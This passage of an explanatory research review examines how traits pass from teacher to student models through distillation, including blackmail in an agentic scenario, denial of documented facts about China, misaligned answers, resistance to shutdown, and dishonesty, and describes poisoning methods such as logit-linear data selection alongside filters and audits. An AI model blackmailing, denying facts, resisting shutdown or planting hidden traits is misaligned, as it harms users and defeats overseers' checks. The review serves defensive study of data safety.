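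The same method failed with a different student, the pretrained version of Qwen3.5-9B, which blackmailed in 0 to 1 per cent of runs after training on Gemma's answers.

Political denial passed more strongly. Qwen3.5-9B often refuses questions about subjects such as Tiananmen or the Uyghurs, or repeats the position of the Chinese state. The researcher trained the pretrained version of Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B on Qwen's answers to the 20,000 general prompts, after a classifier had removed the only four examples that touched on China. On 90 questions about sensitive Chinese topics, Llama actively denied about 1 per cent of documented facts before this training and about 35 per cent after it.

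Part of that rise may come from learning to answer questions at all, since a pretrained model gives fewer clear answers of any kind. But the choice of teacher had a large effect. When the researcher added 660 questions about China with Qwen's answers, the rate rose to 48 per cent. When a more honest teacher, Gemma 3 27B, answered the same 660 questions, the rate fell to about 5 per cent, even though the student had also learned from 20,000 of Qwen's other answers.

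The replication also found that the transfer of negative emotion can depend on the teacher. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress when users keep telling it that it is wrong. A pretrained Qwen picked up a milder form of this from Gemma's answers, even after a judge model had removed every example with visible negative emotion. It picked up less from Llama's answers. In the Gemini experiments, the teacher hardly mattered for this trait, perhaps because the student, Gemini Flash, seems to have some negativity from its own pretraining.

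### A censoring teacher with an uncensored student

The company CTGT published a test on 29 July 2026 that gave the opposite result for political censorship. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher and trained the student, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, only on financial reasoning. CTGT sells distilled models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that distillation is safe. The models it sells do not use Chinese models, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

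The test pairs each question about China with a similar one about another country, to distinguish models that avoid sensitive topics in general from those that avoid them only when they concern China. One pair covers the causes of the famine during China's Great Leap Forward and of the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. DeepSeek attributed the Chinese famine to bad weather and mismanagement and declined to give a death toll. It blamed the Holodomor on Stalin and forced collectivisation and gave a toll of three to five million.

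Four models from four American companies scored every answer from 0 to 100 for censorship. The measure is the average score on the China questions minus the average on their twins. On 76 pairs about core political topics, DeepSeek averaged 71.21 on the China questions and 25.76 on the twins, a gap of 45.45 points. The gap was 0.43 for the untouched GPT-OSS-120B and −1.39 for the student trained by DeepSeek, a tiny difference in the direction of less censorship. DeepSeek's large gap shows that the measure can detect censorship, and the scores also agreed closely with 96 human ratings. The finding that censorship did not transfer therefore looks solid for this teacher, this student and this kind of training.

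CTGT's training was unusual, though. In the Hacker News thread *Show HN*, its chief executive, posting as cgorlla, explained that the team found where the student's reasoning went wrong, inserted a hint there, and trained on the next 100 tokens of the corrected continuation. A reader in the same thread quoted CTGT's count of 176 such examples. If each contained one correction, the teacher could influence at most 17,600 tokens, about as much text as a long magazine article. The Llama student in the open replication was trained on 20,000 complete answers.

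The finance results also suggest that the student took little from DeepSeek in particular. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B did just as well on financial reasoning when it learned from its own corrected answers as when it learned from DeepSeek's.

### Why censorship passed in one test and not the other

Readers of the CTGT result objected that a student trained only on finance had no opportunity to learn about censorship. cgorlla replied that this was the point of the test, because a company distilling for a narrow purpose wants to know whether unrelated habits carry over to the student. The result is useful to such a company, but it is weak evidence about a developer who uses a Chinese model to answer a broad mix of questions.

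But narrow data does not always protect the student. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tuned one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when that served a business goal, and another copy to avoid such harm. Both copies answered the same questions in science, mathematics and technology. They kept only the correct answers and used them to train students from other model families. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

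The students were then tested on ManagerBench, in which an agent must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided the harm in 51.5 per cent of cases after learning from the cautious teacher, 44.7 per cent after learning from the original Qwen3-32B, and 28.1 per cent after learning from the reckless teacher. All three students moved in the expected directions with Qwen teachers. The effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and Granite showed almost none.

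The training method does not seem to explain the CTGT result either. When Tang and Yen used on-policy distillation instead, the Granite student still avoided harm in 42.5 per cent of cases with the cautious teacher and 33.4 per cent with the reckless one. But that version used 6,943 questions, about 40 times as many examples as CTGT used.

The amount of data may matter more than its subject. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, told a teacher model to be evil and had it write off-topic data containing only numbers. The student gave unsafe answers 10.7 per cent of the time after 10,000 examples, 23.0 per cent after 20,000 and 33.7 per cent after 40,000, compared with 2.0 per cent for a control. Repeating a small set of examples did not have the same effect as adding new ones. The teacher and student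 had the same base model, but the results show how a test with 176 examples could miss a trait that a larger run would reveal.

The student's earlier training could matter too. GPT-OSS-120B had already been through post-training, so it had a settled way of answering questions about Chinese politics before it was trained on data from DeepSeek. Llama had only been pretrained and had no settled way of answering, so it may have learned its whole manner of answering from Qwen, including the denials.

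The blackmail results don't fit this explanation, because the chat-trained Nemotron picked up the trait and the pretrained Qwen did not. Blackmail may need a more capable student, since the model has to read the emails, notice the affair and send a message of its own. A Llama with 3 billion parameters clearly could not do this. In one test, it wrote up to 80 emails in the names of every character in the story and none as the agent. But the pretrained Qwen engaged with the scenario and used tools no more erratically than Nemotron did, so capability is at most part of the reason.

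Finally, the traits differ. A willingness to accept harm could affect how a model approaches almost any problem. Censorship of Chinese politics is closer to a backdoor, since it appears only when the topic comes up, so ordinary text may carry little trace of it. The Llama result weakens this comparison, because the denials passed with almost no China-related examples. The broad prompts may have included other political questions, and Qwen's way of handling those may have been enough to pass on the denials.

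The CTGT test and the replication each changed the student, the data and the method at once, so they can't show which change caused the difference in results. To settle this, someone would need to train GPT-OSS-120B on 20,000 broad answers from DeepSeek, and the pretrained Llama on a censoring model's finance answers.

### Why this is probably not subliminal learning

Hidden signals in number lists become much weaker when the teacher and student are different models. Liu and colleagues prompted three models to love owls and had each write number lists, then trained students based on all three models on each model's lists. To make transfer as likely as possible, each student first ranked a teacher's 40,000 lists by how strongly they pointed towards owls, then trained on the top 10,000. The table gives the percentage of the student's answers that named an owl.

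| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

Before training, Qwen and Llama name an owl in about 1 per cent of answers, so they picked up almost none of the trait from another model. When the teacher was misaligned, the Qwen student gave misaligned answers 45.2 per cent of the time after training on Qwen's lists, and less than 1 per cent of the time after training on Llama's or Gemma's. The large effects with Flash, Nemotron and Llama therefore probably have another cause.

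The swapping experiments support the same conclusion. If Gemini's answers carried a hidden signal unrelated to their meaning, it should be present in answers on all topics, as it is in lists of numbers. Replacing the 5 per cent of answers that involve roleplay would then leave most of the signal in place. But replacing them removed the blackmail in Flash, so the meaning of the answers appears to matter. Google DeepMind adds that students did not simply copy their teachers' scores, which one might expect them to do if a hidden signal transferred the traits directly.

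The evidence is mixed, but some experiments have found that traits pass between model families after filtering. Dong and colleagues gave a Qwen teacher a false identity, such as GPT or Claude, removed every mention of that name from its off-topic outputs, and trained a Gemma student on them. Each of the five identities they tried became the student's most likely answer when asked about itself, though some needed 100,000 examples. Preferences for animals and plants also passed between families, but the effect was weaker and noisier. The researchers conclude that using a teacher and student from different families is not a reliable safeguard. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) also found that hidden sentiment passed between model families and survived paraphrasing.

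Small differences in wording also seem to matter in ordinary answers. Only about 2 per cent of positions in Tang and Yen's data were divergence tokens, but excluding them from training reduced the difference between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points. Excluding the same number of random positions did not reduce it. So part of the trait passed through choices that a reader would hardly notice, as in the experiments with numbers. Unlike in those experiments, a large part remained after the researchers excluded the divergence tokens, and most of the students came from other model families.

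### Other explanations for the failure of filtering

If a hidden signal isn't the main cause, something else must explain why deleting the relevant examples has so little effect. Google DeepMind lists several hypotheses, and more than one may be true.

The simplest explanation is that the filter misses mild examples of the trait. An answer that sounds slightly gloomy may pass a check for distress, and thousands of such answers could add up. The open replication tested this by deleting every example that any of three passes of the judge had flagged, which removed 1,988 of the 20,000 examples instead of 1,011. The student's average score for negative emotion fell only from 0.68 to 0.63. Nearly all the extra deleted examples were very mild, and the student could still learn from those that no pass had flagged.

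A dataset may also look odd as a whole even if each example passes the filter. Dang and colleagues compared the cleaned plans from their deletion-prone teacher with plans that the original model wrote for the same prompts. The teacher's plans had about 9 to 14 words and always opened with a command, while the original model's had about 65 words. A simple classifier using only word counts told the two sets apart perfectly. The abrupt style alone could pass on part of the deletion habit, as it seemed to with the control student.

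Another explanation is that the student learns a character. In pretraining, a model is trained on text about many kinds of people and assistants, and fine-tuning may lead it to adopt whichever character best fits the new answers. If an assistant that writes like Gemini would also be one that doubts the date, the student might doubt the date even if no example does. Deleting the date examples wouldn't change which character fits best, but swapping them for examples of the character handling dates normally would. This explains rather well why swapping and deleting have different effects.

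In the simplest version of this idea, the student comes to think it is the teacher and behaves as it believes the teacher does. The replication tested this by removing every response that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The student no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it was just as negative. In the Gemini experiments, the three traits also responded differently to the same changes, which would be surprising if they all came from one "Gemini" character.

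The prompts may cause these traits in some cases. If none of them puts the model under pressure, training never teaches it how to react to pressure, and it falls back on habits from pretraining. Deleting examples can only make this worse. An odd selection of prompts, such as only trick questions, could also teach the model something odd even if the answers were perfect. This kind of explanation fits negative emotion in Gemini better than transfer from the teacher does, but it does not fit date confusion or blackmail, which changed when only the answers changed.

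The base model may also have the behaviour already, so that almost any fine-tuning brings it out. Rosser and Lee found support for this with a small version of Olmo 3's fine-tuning. They chose seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They then ranked 25,000 training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour, using a model that read the examples, the student's internal activations, or influence functions. They removed the top 10 or 25 per cent and trained again.

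For most behaviours, filtering worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10 per cent of the data did not make the model use the word less often. Stripping all bold markers from the training answers didn't reduce the model's use of bold either. When the researchers trained the model on coding problems alone, most behaviours still appeared.

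They think the cause is chat-like data in an earlier stage of Olmo's training, which taught the model how an assistant behaves before fine-tuning began. Filtering worked a little better on an earlier version of the model without that stage. This explanation can't account for date confusion or blackmail in Gemini, since the same base model lost both traits when other teachers wrote the answers. But it does mean that a failed filter alone isn't evidence that a teacher passed anything on.

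Refusal was the exception in Rosser and Lee's work. Filtering reduced it, training on code alone did not produce it, and adding the flagged examples to the coding data brought it back. Rosser and Lee also tested filtering on data where they knew which examples were bad. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misaligned in general, with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7 per cent of the time. The model used as a filter flagged 97 per cent of the bad examples, and removing everything it flagged reduced the rate to zero, while removing 6,000 examples at random reduced it only to 13.9 per cent. So filtering works well when a behaviour comes from particular examples and those examples show it openly.

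## The argument that the source can matter more than the content

Filters work poorly when a behaviour reaches the student through examples that do not openly display it. A developer in that position needs another reason to accept or reject a dataset, and the obvious candidate is the model that produced it. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, suggest tracking provenance and testing the producing model directly. Draganov and colleagues want developers to combine provenance with audits of the data and of the trained model. The reasoning behind such advice has five steps:

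1. A trait can pass from teacher to student through text that does not show it.
2. Filters that read the text therefore miss it.
3. The teacher's identity predicts the student's trait better than the text does.
4. A developer can find out which traits the teacher has.
5. So developers should admit training data by its source as well as by its content.

### Hidden traits and whole-dataset analysis

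The evidence for premise 1 is strongest for number lists. A model could not name the trait behind the lists even with thousands of them in its context. The claim that the text shows nothing is less secure for ordinary prose. Draganov and colleagues told a teacher model to favour the United Kingdom and had it answer everyday questions as briefly as possible. One of their filters, a model given an exact description of how they made the data, removed a list of party supplies that included "bin liners" and a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love". Both phrases are British. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and model judges can often find faint traces of the preference by reading this kind of data.

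The trait sometimes does show in the data, but a developer may still fail to remove it. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 checks, and none consistently stopped the student model from picking up the preference. It is easier to notice that a file has a British flavour than to find every example that contributes to it.

The text also doesn't determine what a student model will learn. Feng and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time after full fine-tuning and 87 per cent of the time after training with a rank-1 LoRA. Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly with 500,000 lists, which counts against the view that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. Two developers could train on the same file and get very different results, so nobody can tell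 from the text alone whether a dataset is safe.

Premise 2 is true of filters that judge one example at a time, but a developer can also analyse the dataset as a whole. SALVE, the search that recovered the teacher's prompt from number lists, also worked when Hu and colleagues mixed the lists with unrelated data, as long as the mixture still changed the student's behaviour. SALVE was less reliable when they biased the teacher by steering its activations instead of prompting it.

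Models can sometimes detect a dataset's hidden effect by reading it. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, collected thousands of datasets that look like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. Machine-learning researchers who read 64 of these datasets predicted the side effect in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A frontier model scored 86 per cent on the same datasets. Performance is worse on data filtered to hide a preference. *Subliminal learning across models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which Claude was given three such datasets and told that poisoning was suspected. Claude identified the hidden target in one of the three.

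These results are a serious objection to the idea that content analysis is useless, but most of the methods need information that a developer may not have. Hu and colleagues ran SALVE on the model that had written the lists, so they needed to know the source to analyze the content.

Other methods require the developer to know the trait already. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* compares the steering vector for each animal with the direction in which training on a dataset would push a model. The two lined up when the researchers had steered the teacher with that animal's vector, more clearly in Google's Gemma than in Llama, but not when they had only prompted the teacher. The paper acknowledges that the researchers would probably not have found the hidden signal without already having the right vectors. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) makes the same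 criticism of existing ways to prevent the transfer. For example, adding the prompt that elicits the trait to the training examples works only if the developer knows which trait to elicit.

### How well the teacher predicts the student

The teacher swaps in Google DeepMind's experiments are the best evidence for premise 3. Changing which model answered a small set of prompts removed date confusion and blackmail, while deleting those prompts did not. *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* also supports premise 3. In its experiment, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 1,000 everyday requests while imitating one of the others. The researchers removed explicit references to any model's identity and trained three open models on the answers.

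The students' writing moved towards the imitated model by an average of about 11 percentage points, as measured by a classifier trained to tell the three teachers apart. But when asked who they were, the students named the imitated model only 0.3 points more often than students trained on the same teacher's normal writing did. They named the family of the model that actually wrote their training data 17.7 points more often than students trained on human answers did. A developer who judged the data by its style would have been misled about the identity the students picked up.

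There were exceptions. When Gemini imitated Claude, the DeepSeek student's claims shifted towards Claude by as much as 28 points. Most conditions had only one training run, and what a model calls itself may have little to do with how it behaves.

The main objection to premise 3 is that some traits depend little on the teacher. In the Gemini experiments, Google DeepMind found that negative emotion in the student depended on the prompts and hardly on which model answered them. Rejecting data from a teacher that showed negative emotion would have done little to reduce it in the student.

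Even when a trait follows the teacher, the strength of the effect depends on the student. Draganov and colleagues used Gemma-3-12B to write one dataset that favoured Ronald Reagan and another that favoured Catholicism, then trained three students on each. The table gives the percentage of the students' answers that showed the planted preference. Students trained on clean data scored zero.

| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
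|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96 | 12 |

Someone who knew the teacher's preferences could have predicted the direction of every result but not its size. None of these experiments compares predictions from the source with predictions from the text on the same datasets, and the premise needs that comparison. The premise is plausible for traits that someone has filtered out of the text. For side effects in general, judging by the frontier model's 86 per cent, the text may often be the better predictor.

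### What tests of a teacher can find

A teacher is usually easier to examine than its data. When Hu and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love an animal, it named that animal in 98 per cent of its answers to questions about favourites, but a reader cannot see this trait in its number lists. Testing a teacher once also covers every dataset it writes under the same conditions, and anyone who uses the teacher may find a fault and report it.

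But tests can miss a trait that nobody thought to test for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes an audit that looks for hidden behaviour in how a model learns when only a few of its parameters can change. Unlike someone asking the model questions, the auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, but does need examples of it. The method's developers have not established how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. Draganov and colleagues' audits of their own trained models sometimes detected that something was wrong, but did worse when the preference appeared only after a password.

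A test can miss a trait it was designed to find. Feng and colleagues noticed that many students of animal-loving teachers answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in replies to everyday questions. They recommend asking both kinds of question.

A developer could examine the trained student instead of the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) does this without the training data, by scoring English words according to how far the student's weight update points towards each one. For almost all of the 30 students, the word for the trait ranked at or near the top of 12,688 words. This is an attractive check on an existing model, but it comes after the developer has paid for the training. The experiment also covers only traits with a short name, such as a liking for stained glass. A tendency to falsify records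 when nobody is looking would be harder to find in a list of words.

Premise 4 is therefore only partly true. A developer can learn some of a teacher's traits, and can learn more about a teacher that many people have used and tested than about a new one.

### A worked example with two teachers

An example with invented numbers shows how much the source can change a developer's estimate. Datasets A and B both contain number lists that have passed the same filter. The developer's tests suggest a 30 per cent chance that teacher A has some unwanted trait and a 2 per cent chance that teacher B has it. A student trained on a teacher's lists ends up with the trait half the time if the teacher has it, and 1 per cent of the time if the teacher does not. The student's chance of having the trait is therefore about 16 per cent with dataset A and 2 per cent with dataset B.

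Write p for the chance that the teacher has the trait, t for the chance that the student then acquires it, and b for the chance that the student shows it regardless. The student's risk is

risk = p·t + (1 − p)·b

For dataset A this is 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.157, or 15.7 per cent. For dataset B it is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0198, or 2.0 per cent. The filter doesn't change either figure, because it passes lists from clean and tainted teachers equally often. A developer who knew that one file came from each teacher, but not which, would have to put both at the average, 8.8 per cent.

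The difference between the two risks simplifies to

risk(A) − risk(B) = (p_A − p_B)(t − b)

If either bracket is zero, the source makes no difference to the estimate. The first is zero when the developer knows equally little about both teachers. For example, if nobody has tested either one and the developer guesses a 10 per cent chance that each has the trait, both risks are 5.9 per cent. The second bracket is close to zero when the trait rarely passes, for example because teacher and student have different base models and the data contains only numbers.

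| Situation | Risk with A (%) | Risk with B (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on both teachers, t = 50% | 15.7 | 2.0 | 13.7 |
| No tests on either teacher, t = 50% | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0 |
| Tests on both teachers, t = 2% | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Tests on both teachers, t = 50%, and both files pass a good whole-dataset check | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The last row assumes a check that flags 90 per cent of files from teachers with the trait and 5 per cent of files from clean teachers. If a file passes, the chance that teacher A has the trait falls from 30 to about 4 per cent, and most of the gap between A and B disappears. As content analysis improves, a developer needs to know less about the source. Single-example filters are far less accurate than this check on number lists.

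### Hidden prompts, rewriting, selection and scoring

Developers need to test a teacher model together with its prompt, because one model name can cover several teachers. The Qwen model that Hu and colleagues used named the chosen animal in 98 per cent of answers when prompted to love it, but in only 4 per cent when the same weights ran with an empty system prompt. A developer whose notes gave only "Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct" could have tested the model without the prompt, found nothing, and accepted lists from a copy that was prompted to love cats. The problem is worse when the teacher runs on another company's servers, since the company may add instructions that its customers cannot see.

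When one model paraphrases another's text, it is unclear which model counts as the source. Gisler and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase the sentences, with strict instructions to preserve the meaning. A second model discarded any paraphrase that was not nearly perfect, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. Compared with a student trained on paraphrases from an unprompted copy, the fresh copy's preference for the animal rose by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins, 11.1 for eagles, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. There was no significant effect for owls.

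The researchers then repeated the test with sentences that insulted the animal. A dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased claims that dolphins are vicious bullies, and the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. The result would probably have been the same if people had written the original sentences, because the trait came from the model that reworded them. In this experiment, a developer who recorded only the original author would list Claude and miss GPT-4.1 nano, which did the paraphrasing.

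A model can also influence a student without writing anything. *Logit-linear selection*, which Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, introduced, starts from an existing collection of preference data. Each item has a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻, all of which people may have written. The researcher picks a system prompt s, such as "You really love owls", and a model that gives each response a probability π. Every item gets the score

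w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

The score measures how much the system prompt shifts the model towards the preferred response over the rejected one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owl prompt raises the preferred response's probability from 0.0010 to 0.0012 and lowers the rejected response's from 0.0010 to 0.0009. The score w is then ln 1.2 − ln 0.9, or about 0.29. The researcher keeps the items with the highest scores and trains a student to favour the preferred response in each. The student tends to behave as if it had the system prompt, which it has never seen.

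Each item pushes the student only slightly, but according to lecture notes from MIT, such weak correlations add up across a dataset and draw out tendencies the model already had. Many pushes would cancel in a random sample, but the method selects items that push the student in the same direction. Feng and colleagues applied it to answers from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and kept the top 5 per cent of items with positive scores. The preference for owls passed to the student, more strongly with low-rank training than with full fine-tuning.

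All of that text came from Stack Exchange, so an accurate record of who wrote it would not hint at owls. The student changed because a model chose which answers to keep. This matters beyond deliberate attacks because developers often use one model to pick the best examples for another. Hu and colleagues report that SALVE reliably recovers the prompt behind such a selection, so analyzing the whole dataset has some value here too.

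Scoring can have a similar effect even when the student writes all of its own training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student write lists of invented syllables or numbers, eight attempts at a time. A judge model scored each attempt, and training made the student more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. The judge was a copy of the student's base model that preferred one animal because of a system prompt or earlier tuning. The student's preferences moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals.

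The relative probability of two animal names typically changed by only about 7 per cent, and the students' choices of animal mostly stayed the same. Kim and Choi did not detect transfer from judges of another model family. But when judges favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those dispositions did appear in the students' answers. The scoring model is the only outside influence in this kind of training, so any account of the source should include it.

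In premise 5, "source" should therefore include every model that wrote, rewrote, selected or scored the training data, and the instructions each one had at the time.

### Finding affected models after a teacher turns out to be bad

A second argument for tracking the source is that it helps with recalls, even if developers know nothing about the teachers when they accept the data. In the invented example, two untested teachers gave the same risk of 5.9 per cent, so knowing their names didn't help developers choose between datasets. Suppose that a year later someone proves that teacher A has the trait. The risk for the student trained on A's lists rises to 50 per cent, while the other student's stays at 5.9 per cent. A developer who kept the names knows which student to test first and may withdraw it in the meantime. Without the names, the developer must estimate the risk for each student at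 about 28 per cent. With hundreds of datasets and dozens of models, that could mean retesting everything.

Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and that turned out, after the model's release, to have made it more dishonest. Anthropic used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8. The problem may have had nothing to do with a bad teacher model, but as with a bad teacher, someone has to work out which other models trained on the data.

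Developers cannot count on identifying the source of training data later. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier to tell which of seven models had written a passage about financial risk. It was right 98.7 per cent of the time on the original passages, 53.1 per cent after another model paraphrased them, and 29.0 per cent after a rewrite in the style of company filings. Random guessing would be right about 14 per cent of the time. Classifiers trained on examples of the same rewriting got above 99 per cent, but a developer with an old file may not know whether or how it was rewritten.

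After a recall, the developer still has to retrain the affected model, probably replacing the bad answers with another teacher's. If the trait doesn't depend on which teacher wrote the answers, the recall may also target models that have nothing wrong with them.

### Why a known source is not enough

Knowing where data came from does not show that it is fit for training. Armstrong tested this by having a small Qwen model write 160 texts, retraining it on 80 of them, and repeating this three times. One version kept the texts the classifier was least able to tie to a known model, another kept those most predictable to a separate reference model, and a third kept texts at random. After each round, Armstrong measured the model's perplexity on human-written text, a standard score that is higher when the model predicts the text less well.

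The score rose by an average of 7.37 points a round when texts were chosen by their apparent source, 7.54 when they were chosen with the reference model and 7.39 when they were chosen at random. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference of about one point in either direction. It was also a limited test of provenance, because the same model wrote all 160 candidates in each round and only the classifier's confidence varied. The result gives no evidence that choosing texts by their apparent source produces a better model, but it does not show that the three methods are equally good.

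A model without a harmful trait can still write data that instils it. Ye and colleagues produced some of their datasets by having a model write ordinary-looking examples from a short description, then revising the description until training on the examples had the side effect they wanted. Their target behaviours included recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. The choice of topics and content in these datasets caused the effect. A rule that admitted everything from a trusted teacher model would admit these datasets, but a frontier model reading the whole file would have a fair chance of predicting the effect.

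## How far back a lineage matters

A developer who accepts data from a known teacher may not know what that teacher trained on. The teacher's ancestors are worth knowing if a trait can survive several rounds of training and a test can miss it along the way. If older models can influence the student only through what the teacher writes, a developer who knew everything about the teacher would learn nothing more from its ancestors, but in practice developers know only what their tests show.

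*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026) still listed whether traits survive several rounds of distillation as a question worth investigating. Vo and colleagues published an experiment on it in September.

### Ten generations of number lists

The experiment began with three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on 90 examples in which every answer named an owl. Each of these three teachers then continued 30,000 lists of numbers. A filter kept only answers made of digits and punctuation, and a fresh copy of the original Qwen model was trained on them. That student wrote the number lists for the next fresh copy, and so on to the tenth generation. Only the three teachers saw text about owls. Every model started from the same base, which made transfer as easy as possible.

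The researchers asked every model 20 questions that required choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. The original Qwen model never mentioned one in 300 answers.

They also measured the trait inside the models. Let h(M, q) be the activations of model M at one layer after it reads question q. A teacher's displacement is the average of h(teacher, q) − h(base, q) over a separate set of questions. To score a lineage, the researchers combined the displacements of the *other two* lineages' teachers into a single direction v of length 1, and computed

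score = v · [h(student, q) − h(base, q)]

This score measures how far the student has moved from the original model along v, the direction in which learning to love owls moves a model. Because v comes from the other lineages, quirks of the student's own teacher can't produce a high score.

The table shows both measures, averaged over the three lineages, with the internal score taken at layer 24 of 28. Vo and colleagues extrapolated the last two rows from the trend in the first ten generations.

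| Generation | Answers mentioning an owl (%) | Internal score (% of the teacher's) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 55.6 | about 75 |
| 10 | 21.1 | 57.5 |
| 30 (extrapolated) | – | 51 |
| 100 (extrapolated) | – | 45 |

The largest drop in the rate of owl answers comes at the first step, the only one where the training data changes from sentences about owls to numbers. After that the rate falls more slowly. Each generation kept about 86 per cent of the previous one's rate up to generation five, and about 93 per cent from there to generation ten.

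The internal score flattens much sooner. It fits a power law, proportional to k^−0.11 at generation k, so it falls only about 7 per cent each time the chain doubles in length. A curve fitted to generations one to seven predicted the next three almost exactly (at generation ten, both the predicted and measured scores were 0.575). But accuracy over three generations is weak support for a forecast of ninety. The researchers point out that ten generations are too few to tell whether the score slowly declines to zero or stops at some floor. The internal score also doesn't predict how often a model will talk about owls. If the share of answers that mention an owl kept falling by 7 per cent a generation, it would be only about one in twenty by generation 30.

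### Clearing a middle link by testing it

The researchers trained the models in each lineage, and had them write their numbers, under Qwen's default system prompt. When the researchers removed that prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls altogether. The internal score fell but stayed positive on all 20 questions in all three lineages.

| System prompt during the test | Teachers' answers mentioning an owl (%) | Tenth generation's answers mentioning an owl (%) | Tenth generation's internal score (% of its score under the default prompt) |
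|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 100 | 21.1 | 100 |
| Empty | 80 | 0 | 30 |
| Names ChatGPT | 97 | 1.7 | 67 |

The teachers still named owls in 80 per cent of answers under the empty prompt, so that prompt can reveal the preference. To check whether the leftover signal could still have an effect, the researchers took the average difference between a tenth-generation student's activations and the original model's, and added it to the activations of an untouched Qwen. That model then mentioned owls in 18.9 per cent of its answers under the empty prompt. The same procedure with a control student, whose lineage began with an ordinary Qwen, produced no mentions of owls. The added difference was nearly as large as the activations it changed, so the result shows that the student's change can produce the trait, but not that the trait would appear in normal use.

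Under the empty prompt, even the first generation mentioned an owl in only 2 of 180 answers, both in the same lineage. Yet that generation's number lists, written under the default prompt, passed the preference on through nine more models. A developer who tested a first-generation student without a system prompt would probably have wrongly approved it as a teacher.

Nobody has yet shown what happens with a parent that is silent under every prompt. Vo and colleagues list this as future work. But a clean test on a middle link is clearly weaker evidence than it looks, and the link's ancestry changes how much to trust it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A has a harmful trait, that B trained on A's output, and that such a trait passes half the time. A test on B catches the trait in 60 per cent of the cases where it is present, and B passes. The chance that B has it anyway is

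0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.29

or 29 per cent. If the developer knew nothing against A and put the starting chance at 2 per cent, the same clean test would leave 0.8 per cent. If the test caught 99 per cent of cases, the chance with a bad ancestor would fall to about 1 per cent, and A's identity would hardly matter. Knowing the immediate teacher is enough only when the tests on it are very good.

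The internal score could in theory replace the missing behaviour, but Vo and colleagues needed the owl-loving teachers to build it, and a developer who doesn't know which trait to look for has no such teachers. Measuring the student's own displacement requires only the student and its base, but the developer still has to work out what it does. A positive score also doesn't prove that the trait works. One lineage never passed on the preference and its displacement produced no owls, yet its score was still 15 to 18 per cent of its teacher's under the default prompt.

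### Why these chains may be unusually durable

The experiment covers one harmless preference in one model, tuned with a rank-16 LoRA, the kind of training under which subliminal learning is strongest. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed. All eight named an owl in every test answer, but the share of their number answers that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent, because some kept writing words where the task called for digits. The researchers fixed the first lineage's seed in advance but chose the other two lineages because most of their answers passed the filter. The 21.1 per cent therefore describes these three chains, not what a typical teacher would produce.

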